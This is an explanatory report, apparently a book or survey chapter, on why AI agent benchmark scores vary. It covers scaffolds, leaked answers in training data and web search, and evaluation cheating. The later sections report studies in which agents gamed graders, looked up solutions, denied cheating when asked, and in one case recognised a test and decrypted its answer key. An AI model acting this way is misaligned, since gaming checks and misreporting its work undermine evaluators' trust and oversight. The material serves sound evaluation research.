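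| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

For Opus 4.7, the 14-point gap has a 95% interval of 6 to 22 points. Starace's headline figure for this gap is 28 points because it leaves out attempts that ended in a particular error from Anthropic's servers, while the table counts them as wrong. These errors tended to occur after the software had discarded earlier steps to save space, so leaving the attempts out may remove some of the longer and harder ones. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

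The ReAct scaffold also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them better shows the effect of how a scaffold organizes the work. Their scores differed by only 2 to 4 points for Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5, but by 11 for Gemini and 20 for Haiku, and neither scaffold was better for every model. Starace ran all five models with their reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than it would be in a vendor's own run.

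### Why the results differ

The quality of the weakest scaffold explains more of the disagreement than anything else. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of coding tasks with a basic adapter connecting the scaffold OpenClaw to the benchmark, and 71.2% with a full adapter. The basic adapter made the model write its changes in a strict text format, where a wrong line number could invalidate a good solution. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the software produced the text. The 52-point gap shows how easily a bad adapter can hide what a model can do, but not how much scores differ between two well-built scaffolds.

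*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this explanation. It ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office-type tasks, once each. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B. Two scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot, did clearly worse overall than the other five. Leaving them out cuts the average gap from about 10 points to about 4, and Qwen's from 39.2 to 6.8. Dropping the worst scaffolds after seeing the results would shrink the gaps somewhat anyway, but not by this much. The explanation also fits the rest of the evidence, since both METR and Liu and Han compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, while HAL's largest gaps involve a generalist scaffold that did badly.

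Training a model for one scaffold is a weaker explanation. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench and 9.5 on SWE-bench Pro when it moved to Claude Code, but showed no detectable gain on METR's tasks. If Anthropic's training were the main cause, the advantage should have appeared there too. Liu and Han found that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code, where it solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks, than in mini-SWE-agent, where it solved 37, or OpenCode, where it solved 38. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also gained no advantage on those tasks from DeepSeek's own scaffold. Narrow training can still have a large effect, however, and Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another.

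Longer tasks give a scaffold more chances to fail, for example when the working text outgrows the context window. mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten that text, and 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at the hard tasks ended for this reason. Most of those attempts were at tasks the model also failed in the other scaffolds, so the effect on the score was small. METR's agents had budgets of at least 8 million tokens for long tasks, and the scaffolds still made no clear difference. Length seems to worsen a scaffold's existing weakness rather than cause a gap by itself.

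Sample size accounts for much of the apparent conflict among the smaller studies. Fifty tasks are too few to tell a scaffold that adds 8 points from one that adds nothing, so two good studies could easily report opposite results. Even a run of 445 tasks can give a misleading result. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have counted as statistically significant if they had published only that run.

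Tuning on the test tasks probably inflates some of the larger published gains, although the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues list a gain of 13.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from new prompts, extra software and self-checks, and one of 7.3 points from an automated search for a better scaffold. Their list doesn't show which tasks the developers used for tuning. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score on one set of tasks will keep some that helped only by chance. Yao and colleagues checked how well such choices carry over to other tasks by picking the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and testing it on others. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this changed the average score by less than 0.2 points, though it raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points. HAL had a more blatant case, a customer-service scaffold whose built-in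 examples included actual test questions. Kapoor and colleagues removed the scaffold from their results.

### How large a gap has to be

When two vendors each run their own model on several hundred coding tasks, a gap of more than about 10 points is unlikely to come from the scaffolds alone. That threshold is a judgment based on the studies above, not a statistical limit. Among the five better scaffolds in *Harness-Bench*, no model's score varied by more than 9.5 points. The SWE-bench Pro gap was also 9.5 points, and the clearest exception in Liu and Han's larger set was 8 to 9. An ordinary scaffold difference is enough to explain the whole of a gap under 5 points. The four DeepSWE scores from September's launch tables span 8 points, so scaffolds could explain their entire ranking.

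The threshold should be higher for a smaller test. With about 50 tasks, rerun noise alone can reach 10 points. Combining it with a 10-point scaffold difference gives √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so a threshold of 15 is reasonable.

The rule assumes that each vendor chose a scaffold that suits its model, as it has every reason to. The rule doesn't hold when one score comes from a vendor's own scaffold and the other from an outside tester's. Zhang and colleagues report that Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in a standard scaffold and 72% to 75% in xAI's own. They also cite Epoch AI's finding that changing only the scaffold moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points on the same test. A gap in such a comparison should be well above 15 points before a reader credits it to the model. If the outside scaffold fits the model badly, as the generalist scaffold did in HAL, even a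 30-point gap may not be enough.

For question-answering tests, the threshold depends on how much the scaffold does. The coding results hardly apply to a no-tools run of GPQA Diamond or HLE, where sampling error and the prompt more likely explain a small gap. Search and code together raised the HLE scores of most of the recent Claude models by only 7 to 8 points. Two competent scaffolds that both provide these tools should therefore rarely differ by more than about 8 points with models at that level. Weaker models can depend more on their tools, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in OpenRouter's comparison of search providers.

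Telling models apart on BrowseComp requires a wider score gap than on coding benchmarks, because most of the score depends on searching. The closest controlled evidence comes from GAIA, where changing the scaffold and tools moved Opus 4.7's score by at least 14 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 17. No one has run a similar comparison on BrowseComp, so a gap of less than about 20 points between two vendors could still come from their scaffolds and search tools.

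## Leaked answers in training data and in web search

An agent can also score well because it has access to the answers. **Training contamination** occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. It can raise a score even when the agent has no tools. **Search-time contamination** occurs when an agent searches during the test and finds material derived from it, such as a web page that lists the questions with their answers.

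Writing a test after a model's training cut-off keeps the answers out of its training data, but doesn't stop an agent from finding them through web search. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3% for its predecessor. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) points out that the exam opened on March 21, after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized the problems. But Anthropic published the score two months after the exam, and by then an agent with web search could have looked for posted solutions. Later models will also have training data that extends past March 2026, so the exam's date won't protect against leaks into their training data.

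A cut-off date may not cover all the training data either. Anthropic gives May 2025 as the end date for the public web data used to train Claude Opus 4.6. It also trained the model on data from contractors, other companies and users, but gives no end date for that data.

### Signs that a model has seen the test

Developers can search their own training data for test questions. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs from a test, which works well for multiple-choice tests such as GPQA. For longer tests, it removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. It also removed documents with canary strings, unique text that test makers add to their files so that developers can recognize and exclude them. Anthropic then checked the remaining data by hand and found little contamination for many tests,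 including HLE.

These filters still missed some copies of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.5 mistakenly calculated a probability of 27,903/32,768. The problem asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would have been 60,671, but the model wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic found that reworded problems, official solutions and answers written by other models had stayed in the training data. When Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 99.8% on the 2025 AIME, Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the score.

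Text matching misses reworded or reformatted questions. Canary strings work only if everyone who copies the test keeps them. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports copies of HLE and GPQA with the strings removed. Outsiders can't use either method on a commercial model because they don't have its training data.

Outsiders can instead test what the model recalls. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* describes two such tests for coding benchmarks. In the first, the model sees only the description of a software fault and has to name the file that needs fixing. In the second, it also sees the current file and has to reproduce the official version of a function. Success at either test suggests that the model has seen the project before. A model that fails may still have seen it, because it might have recalled the answer with a different prompt. The method is also harder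 to use on HLE or GPQA, where the answer is a number, a name or a letter. A model that gives the right letter may have memorized it, worked it out or guessed.

Another approach is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Han and colleagues cite GSM1k, which used this method on grade-school arithmetic and found evidence of contamination in many model families. Anthropic did something similar for CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, after finding most of the test's question-answer pairs in Claude Mythos Preview's training data. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of notes on the model's system card, every model tested scored slightly higher on a 100-question remix than on the original, which suggests that memorization had little effect.

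This method can detect only large effects unless the new set of questions is large. For a model that scores around 80%, a set of 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The new questions may also be easier than the old ones, which would hide the effect of memorization. For some tests, equivalent questions are hard to write. Anthropic found a large share of the images from MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about pictures, in its training data and had no good way to make new versions of them, so it left that score out of the card.

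### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had released the benchmark in August 2024 with 500 tasks, chosen from 1,699 candidates after three engineers independently checked each one. In each task, an agent gets a description of a software fault and the project's code from before the fix, and hidden tests then check its changes. The tasks come from 12 open-source projects, so the official fixes are public, and many developers train their models on such code.

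OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) opens with the slow rise of the best score, from 74.9% to only 80.9% in six months. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In about 49 of these, the hidden tests reject correct solutions that differ from the official fix in some detail. For example, one task requires a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. In about 26 others, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

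The flawed tasks made contamination easier to detect. An agent that has only the description should nearly always fail them, so a pass suggests that it had information about the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires an option named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the software framework Django had added an option with this name around version 4.1.

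Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, so memory could account for about six points of GPT-5.2's 80% score. The true figure could be lower, because a model can sometimes guess a hidden name and OpenAI doesn't attribute all 31 passes to memory. It could also be higher, because memory may have helped on ordinary tasks, where a pass isn't evidence of memory.

OpenAI then tested recall directly in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task or its fix, and changed its approach according to the replies. GPT-5 could see the official fix, so a separate model checked that it hadn't given too much away. OpenAI published one striking example for each model:

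- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's identification number. It reproduced details of the description and the official fix, including the exact new rule for valid usernames.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of a one-sentence description and produced the exact condition that the fix had added to Django, though it placed the condition a few lines too early.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the right file and function in the astronomy package Astropy and quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word.

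The Claude example is the weakest of the three. The lines Claude quoted are the ones the fix deleted, so any agent attempting the task would see them in the code it received. Quoting them from memory shows that Claude knew Astropy's source code, but not necessarily that it knew the fix. The Gemini example is much harder to explain unless the model was trained on the fix or on a later version of the code.

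OpenAI concludes that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect "how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time". Its examples support the narrower claim that the models had seen some of the tasks or the code behind them. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so its evidence can't show how much of the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% came from memory.

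Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that memory may affect the ranking of models less than their scores. According to *SWE-bench*, another page of notes on the system card, a Claude model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory, looking for copied code and distinctive comments and ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any model from all the models' scores. Claude Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead however strict the threshold for flagging was. However, this filter would miss a model that used a remembered idea without copying any text.

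Contamination also matters less when testers compare scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, because the model and its training data stay the same. It matters most when they compare models from different developers, which may have seen different amounts of the test.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where its recall test had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because of the quality of the tasks, not contamination. An audit had found that about 30% of them were broken.

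### Copies of the test in search results

Han and colleagues at Scale AI were the first to measure search-time contamination. In May and June 2025, they tested three search agents from Perplexity: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. The agents answered all of HLE and SimpleQA once and the full 448-question GPQA four times. The team counted a question as contaminated if an agent's sources included a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, with the benchmark's name in the page's address.

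On HLE, this happened on about 3.4% of questions for each of the three agents. The rates were 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. Users must request access to the official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face, but other people had uploaded copies without this restriction. In one HLE example, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in an unrestricted copy and submitted the copied answer, which was correct.

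Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on the contaminated HLE questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, about 7 points above their accuracy on the others. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, and was sometimes slightly lower.

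These differences could arise without copying if the contaminated questions were easier. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which is much better evidence that the agents had been using the leaked answers. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that did not appear in the earlier comparison.

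The researchers then ran the complete benchmarks under several restrictions:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No search | Far lower scores on HLE and SimpleQA. With search, Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on HLE and more than twice as high on SimpleQA |
| Hugging Face blocked | Slightly lower scores than with normal search on HLE and SimpleQA |
| Only Hugging Face allowed | Lower scores on HLE and SimpleQA than with the date cut-off |
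| Only pages from before the benchmark's release | Lower scores than with normal search on HLE and SimpleQA, especially for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, but well above no search |

GPQA scores hardly changed under any of these conditions, which suggests that the models didn't need search for most of the questions they got right. Search leaks are therefore less of a concern for GPQA scores than for HLE scores, though questions from both benchmarks may still have leaked into training data.

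The result with the date cut-off is the most interesting, because the cut-off could catch leaks on any website. An HLE question shouldn't require information from after HLE's release, so a lower score with the cut-off suggests that some agents were finding answers on newer pages. But the cut-off also removes newer pages that explain a topic well without mentioning HLE. Perplexity's filter relies on the dates websites supply, so it may also let through some new pages and block some old ones. The drop in score therefore only roughly indicates how much contamination there was beyond Hugging Face.

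Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools couldn't read its dataset previews. The 3.4% rate is specific to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025, and a stronger agent or a better search tool could find more copies.

### Pages that mention the test and pages that give the answer

Some pages about a benchmark don't contain its answers, and answers also appear on sites other than Hugging Face. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind *MedicalHarness*, looks more widely and distinguishes three levels of leakage.

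**Benchmark metadata leakage** occurs when search results include a web address associated with the benchmark or with exam questions. Wang and colleagues detected it by matching addresses against a list of patterns. The list includes words as common as "test" and "question", so it probably flags many harmless medical pages.

**Question-context leakage** occurs when the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage the question came from, without the answer. The detector measures the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question.

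**Explicit answer leakage** means that a page the agent retrieved contains both the question and its correct answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged these leaks under strict instructions not to count similar questions with different details. When people checked its decisions on MedQA, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real. On part of Medbullets, another test, all of the leaks it flagged were real, and it found 83% of the leaks that people found. The Medbullets figures rest on very few cases, since the model flagged answer leaks at only ten steps in the entire run.

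In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's search model, on 6,803 questions from six medical and scientific benchmarks. They also ran the model without search and tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, the base model it was developed from. In the table, HLE-149 is a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE that reviewers had checked for errors.

| Benchmark | Base model | Agent without search | Agent with search | Questions with a leaked answer |
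|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 83.6% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 70.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 89.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 21.8% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE-149 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 67.5% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

The base-model column makes it possible to separate the effect of the extra training from that of search. On HLE-149, the extra training added 2.7 points and search added 9.4. On MedQA, the extra training added more than search did. The scores without search aren't a perfectly clean baseline, because the models may have seen some MedQA answers in training. MedQA has been public since 2020, and many websites have copied its questions.

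MedMCQA had by far the most leaks. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which appear on many exam-preparation sites. Search also raised the score most on this benchmark, by almost 15 points. On MedXpertQA, less than 1% of the questions had leaked answers, but search still raised the score by 12 points, so search can clearly help without leaks.

On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time before it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time on the next step. Part of this increase is because Wang and colleagues counted a step with no answer as wrong. The other two levels of leakage had no consistent benefit. Even a leaked answer could briefly mislead the agent if the website listed the options in a different order.

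Leaks may also have little effect on the score of a strong model. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without it. Valyu, an agent that searches more selective sources, retrieved no leaked answers on the same questions. It did retrieve them on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in PubMed, a medical database Valyu can search. Wang and colleagues give the rate as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 questions in another. At either rate, using a specialized search engine doesn't prevent leaks if the test's questions come from the material it searches.

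### How many points leaks can add

The effect of leaks on a score depends on how many questions they affect and how much they help on those questions. If agents find leaks on a share *s* of the questions, and their accuracy on those questions is *L* with the leaks and *C* without them, then

inflation = *s* × (*L* − *C*)

For Sonar Deep Research on HLE, *s* is 3.4%. If the leaks caused the 20-point difference between contaminated and other questions, they added 0.034 × 20, or about 0.7 points, to the total score. If we instead use the 15% drop after blocking, and read it as percentage points, the estimate is about 0.5 points. The inflation can't exceed *s*, or 3.4 points, which would require every leak to have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

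A 0.7-point difference could change the order of two nearly tied models, but it is too small to explain the benefit of tools on HLE, where Claude Mythos Preview gained 7.9 points from them. If leaks raise accuracy by 20 points on the questions they affect, they would have to affect about 40% of the questions to produce that gain.

These calculations cover only the leaks that researchers detected, so they give a floor for the total inflation. Han and colleagues looked at one website and relied on the benchmark's name appearing in the address. They would have missed a personal blog that discusses an HLE question, or a copy on Hugging Face under another name. When testers know how reliable a detector is, they can adjust for what it misses:

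true share ≈ detected share × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged leaks that are real, and recall is the share of real leaks that the detector flags. With the rates from Medbullets, the true share would be about 1.2 times the detected share (1/0.83). Nobody has measured the recall of Han and colleagues' method, so their 3.4% can't be corrected this way.

*C* is the hardest number to estimate, because the agent didn't answer the same questions without the leaks. Substituting its accuracy on the other questions can be misleading. Suppose an agent gets 85% of the unleaked questions right. The leaked questions are mostly harder, and the leaks raise its accuracy on them from 60% to 80%. The leaks add 20 points, but the agent still scores 5 points lower on the leaked questions than on the unleaked ones.

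Question difficulty probably affected Wang and colleagues' results. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 86.1% on questions where it encountered benchmark metadata and 90.2% on the rest. On HLE-149, the corresponding scores were 29.2% and 20.8%. Agents tend to search longer when a question is hard, which gives them more chances to encounter a suspicious web address. This could explain the lower score on MedMCQA.

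Wang and colleagues' main finding, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, seems to depend on the same kind of comparison. The agent scored 24.8% on all of HLE-149 and 20.8% on the questions without metadata leakage, a gap of 4 points. But it retrieved leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, so the leaked answers that Wang and colleagues detected can have added at most 2 points. The difference between the questions with and without metadata leakage could also be due to chance, since each group has fewer than 80 questions.

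MedMCQA may be a stronger case than the one in the headline. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers. If it would have matched its 85% accuracy on the other questions without the leaks, they added about 2.5 points to its total score. If it would have scored only 72.5%, its overall accuracy without search, they added about 5.4 points. The best way to narrow this range is to block the leaked pages and rerun the same questions, as Han and colleagues did.

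### Countermeasures

**Blocklists** stop an agent from opening pages known to contain a test. For the HLE run with tools, Anthropic blocked Claude Opus 4.6 from addresses that matched a list of fewer than 30 patterns. Some patterns cover entire websites, including Hugging Face, Scale AI and several homework sites. Others cover single pages, such as the paper that introduced HLE, a post on X and a discussion on the forum Hacker News. Someone has to find a leak before adding it to the list, so a list from February can't include a copy uploaded in March. Blocking an entire site such as Hugging Face also removes useful technical pages along with the copied tests.

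**Transcript review** can catch leaks that get past the blocklist, and testers then mark the confirmed ones as wrong answers. The reviewing model can miss leaks, as it missed three in this run. Outsiders usually can't repeat the review, because commercial research agents tend to show only a summary and a list of sources.

Marking contaminated answers as wrong can also make a score too low, because the agent might have answered correctly anyway. Anthropic found 11 contaminated answers in a multi-agent run of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the system still got eight right. The corrected score was 86.6%, compared with 85.9% if all 11 had been marked wrong. Rerunning is fairer, but it costs more and needs a working blocklist.

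**Fixed document collections** replace the open web with a set of documents, such as the roughly 100,000 in BrowseComp-Plus, so no one can add a page of answers. Giving every agent the same documents also removes differences between search providers. But finding a page among 100,000 documents is a different task from finding it on the web, so the score may not predict how well an agent would search for a real user. A fixed collection also doesn't prevent training contamination. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp-Plus without any search, so a model may be able to answer many of the questions from what it learned in training or by guessing.

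**Held-out test sets** keep questions or answers private and can protect against both kinds of contamination. According to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, the 1,865 tasks in SWE-bench Pro include held-out and commercial code as well as public projects. The ARC Prize Foundation uses private questions for ARC-AGI, a pair of tests in which a model has to infer the rule behind a grid pattern from a few examples. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94% on the private questions of ARC-AGI-1, but Anthropic had trained it on the public ones, so it was familiar with the format even though it hadn't seen the private answers.

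Private questions can still leak. To test a commercial model, evaluators usually have to send the questions to its developer's servers, and an agent with web search may send parts of them to a search company. Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread test material further. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for errors or verify the score.

HLE has both public and private questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely reason. Only people with access to the private set can make that comparison.

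## Passes gained without solving the task

Private questions make it harder for an agent to find the answers, but it may still get a **shortcut pass**, which means passing without solving the task in the way the test's designers intended. The agent may have copied a leaked answer or satisfied the grader without producing a real solution.

Automatic graders miss shortcuts because they check the result and not the steps that led to it. BrowseComp's grader compares a short answer with the key, so a copied answer passes as easily as a researched one. In a coding benchmark, the grader can check only whether certain tests pass, so a change that passes them counts as a fix even if it would be useless in the real project. To detect shortcuts, a person or another model has to read the transcript of the agent's steps.

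An agent can take a shortcut without breaking any stated rule. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considers whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended, according to its *Background* page on the problem. If nobody tells an agent to stay off the web, looking up a solution may be reasonable, but the score no longer measures the skill the evaluator wanted to test. Such shortcuts also put models that keep to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage.

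### NIST's review of its own logs

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported what CAISI found when it searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which the agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring.

| Benchmark | Category | Share of logs with a successful shortcut |
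|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the agent has to find a secret string. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a known software flaw.

The rates are lower bounds because the language models that reviewed the transcripts may have missed some cases. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how several models rated each transcript with access to the intended solution, and people then confirmed every successful case.

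Averages across models also hide large differences between them. CAISI found five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. Those cases make up 0.2% of the logs from five models, but 1% of o4-mini's 498 tasks. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks were flawed. On most of the benchmarks, failed attempts at a shortcut were much more common than successful ones.

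CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to review transcripts, close loopholes, state the rules in the agent's instructions and fail any attempt that breaks them. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in security tests it lets agents use the internet only to install software and visit approved sites. BrowseComp can't be run offline because its task is to search the web.

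CAISI also wants evaluators to publish their transcripts or, if they can't, their configurations and review methods. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned this only by reading their transcripts.

### An audit of 22 models

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger problem in July 2026. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. Each model tried each task once under each of three sets of instructions, which produced 1,518 transcripts. A language model judged every transcript, a program searched for signs of cheating that the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disputes.

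The headline figures come from the 506 attempts in which the instructions didn't mention cheating. The agents passed in 210 of them. The audit found cheating in 78 of those passes and none in the other 132.

pass rate = 210/506 = 41.5%

share of passes with cheating = 78/210 = 37.1%

solve rate = 132/506 = 26.1%

Agents also cheated in 89 attempts that failed. Counting those, they cheated in a third of all attempts. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never cheated, and it passed none of the tasks.

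Kouremetis and colleagues contrast their results with the 0.3% in NIST's review and the 3.4% in Meerkat, an April 2026 study, but these rates have different denominators. NIST divided by all attempts, including failures. The comparable rate for Kouremetis and colleagues is 78/506, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times NIST's. Meerkat divided by passes, so its rate is comparable to their 37.1%, which is about 11 times Meerkat's.

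Kouremetis and colleagues found more cheating than NIST partly because they defined it more broadly. They counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any attempt at a shortcut, even one that contributed nothing to the answer, whereas NIST counted only successes that resulted from cheating. Their agents also had dedicated search tools, while NIST's reached the web by running code, and nearly all of their models were newer. NIST's instructions for Cybench didn't forbid looking up solutions, so they can't explain its low rate, although Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may have discouraged cheating.

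*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on security tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore can't skip the audit and just ask the agent what it did.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues tried two instructions against cheating. The milder one told agents to solve the task legitimately and not look for the answer. The stricter one listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

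| Instruction | Attempts | Passes | Passes with cheating | Clean passes | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 210 | 78 | 132 | 26.1% |
| Milder | 483 | 204 | 30 | 174 | 36.0% |
| Stricter | 506 | 185 | 11 | 174 | 34.4% |

The middle row leaves out Grok 4.20, which mostly ended its attempts without doing anything.

Even under the stricter instruction, eight models cheated in at least one passing attempt. Attempts in which agents searched the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but attempts in which they looked for answers inside the testing environment rose from 15 to 20. Instructions are easy to add but only a partial remedy, so testers still have to secure the environment.

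The increase in clean passes is more interesting, because it suggests that agents often took shortcuts on tasks they could have solved without them. The effect is large for some models:

| Model | All passes, no instruction | Clean passes, no instruction | Clean passes, milder | Clean passes, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
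| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two of those passes were clean, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. Under the milder instruction, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks cleanly, so its score of ten was close to the number it could solve cleanly.

Solve rates can also give a misleading ranking. Without an instruction, GPT-5.5 has 15 clean passes and Claude Opus 4.8 has 8. Under the milder instruction, Opus 4.8 leads by 20 to 17. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so this three-task lead could be chance, but Opus 4.8's rise from 8 to 20 is far too large to be explained that way.

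### Correcting a pass rate

Let *P* be the pass rate, *c* the share of passes that used a shortcut, and *h* the share of those passes that the agent would have earned without it. Then

solve rate = *P* × (1 − *c*)

corrected score = *P* × (1 − *c*) + *P* × *c* × *h*

The 22 models score 26.1% if every shortcut pass is marked as a failure, which assumes that *h* is 0, and 41.5% if the scores are left alone, which assumes that *h* is 1. The solve rates under the two instructions, 34% and 36%, are probably better estimates of what the models could solve without shortcuts, and they imply that *h* is between about 0.5 and 0.65. This range is rough because some of the extra clean passes may be on tasks where a shortcut had failed.

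Anthropic measured *h* more directly by rerunning the 11 contaminated questions (0.9% of the test) from Claude Opus 4.6's multi-agent BrowseComp run. Eight answers were still correct, so *h* was 73%, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent run, Anthropic found three cases that its original check had missed and marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic also found 11 cases for the multi-agent version of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only five answers were still correct in the rerun, and the score fell by about half a point.

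How Opus 4.6 got its answers matters more than these corrections, which hardly affect a comparison between models. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the model detected that it was under evaluation, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the answer key. A blocklist of known pages is a weak defense against an agent that can work out which test it is taking. Anthropic's correction notice groups all 11 of its cases as "unintended solutions", so the model may not have recognized the test in every one.

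Shortcuts can change scores much more when solutions are easy to reach. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran SWE-bench Pro in a stricter scaffold that blocked several ways answers could leak. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one. The stricter scaffold may have lowered scores for other reasons too. Even so, a 10-point gap between two vendors' scores on this test could arise because only one of them blocked the leaks.

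### Lower rates in the newest models

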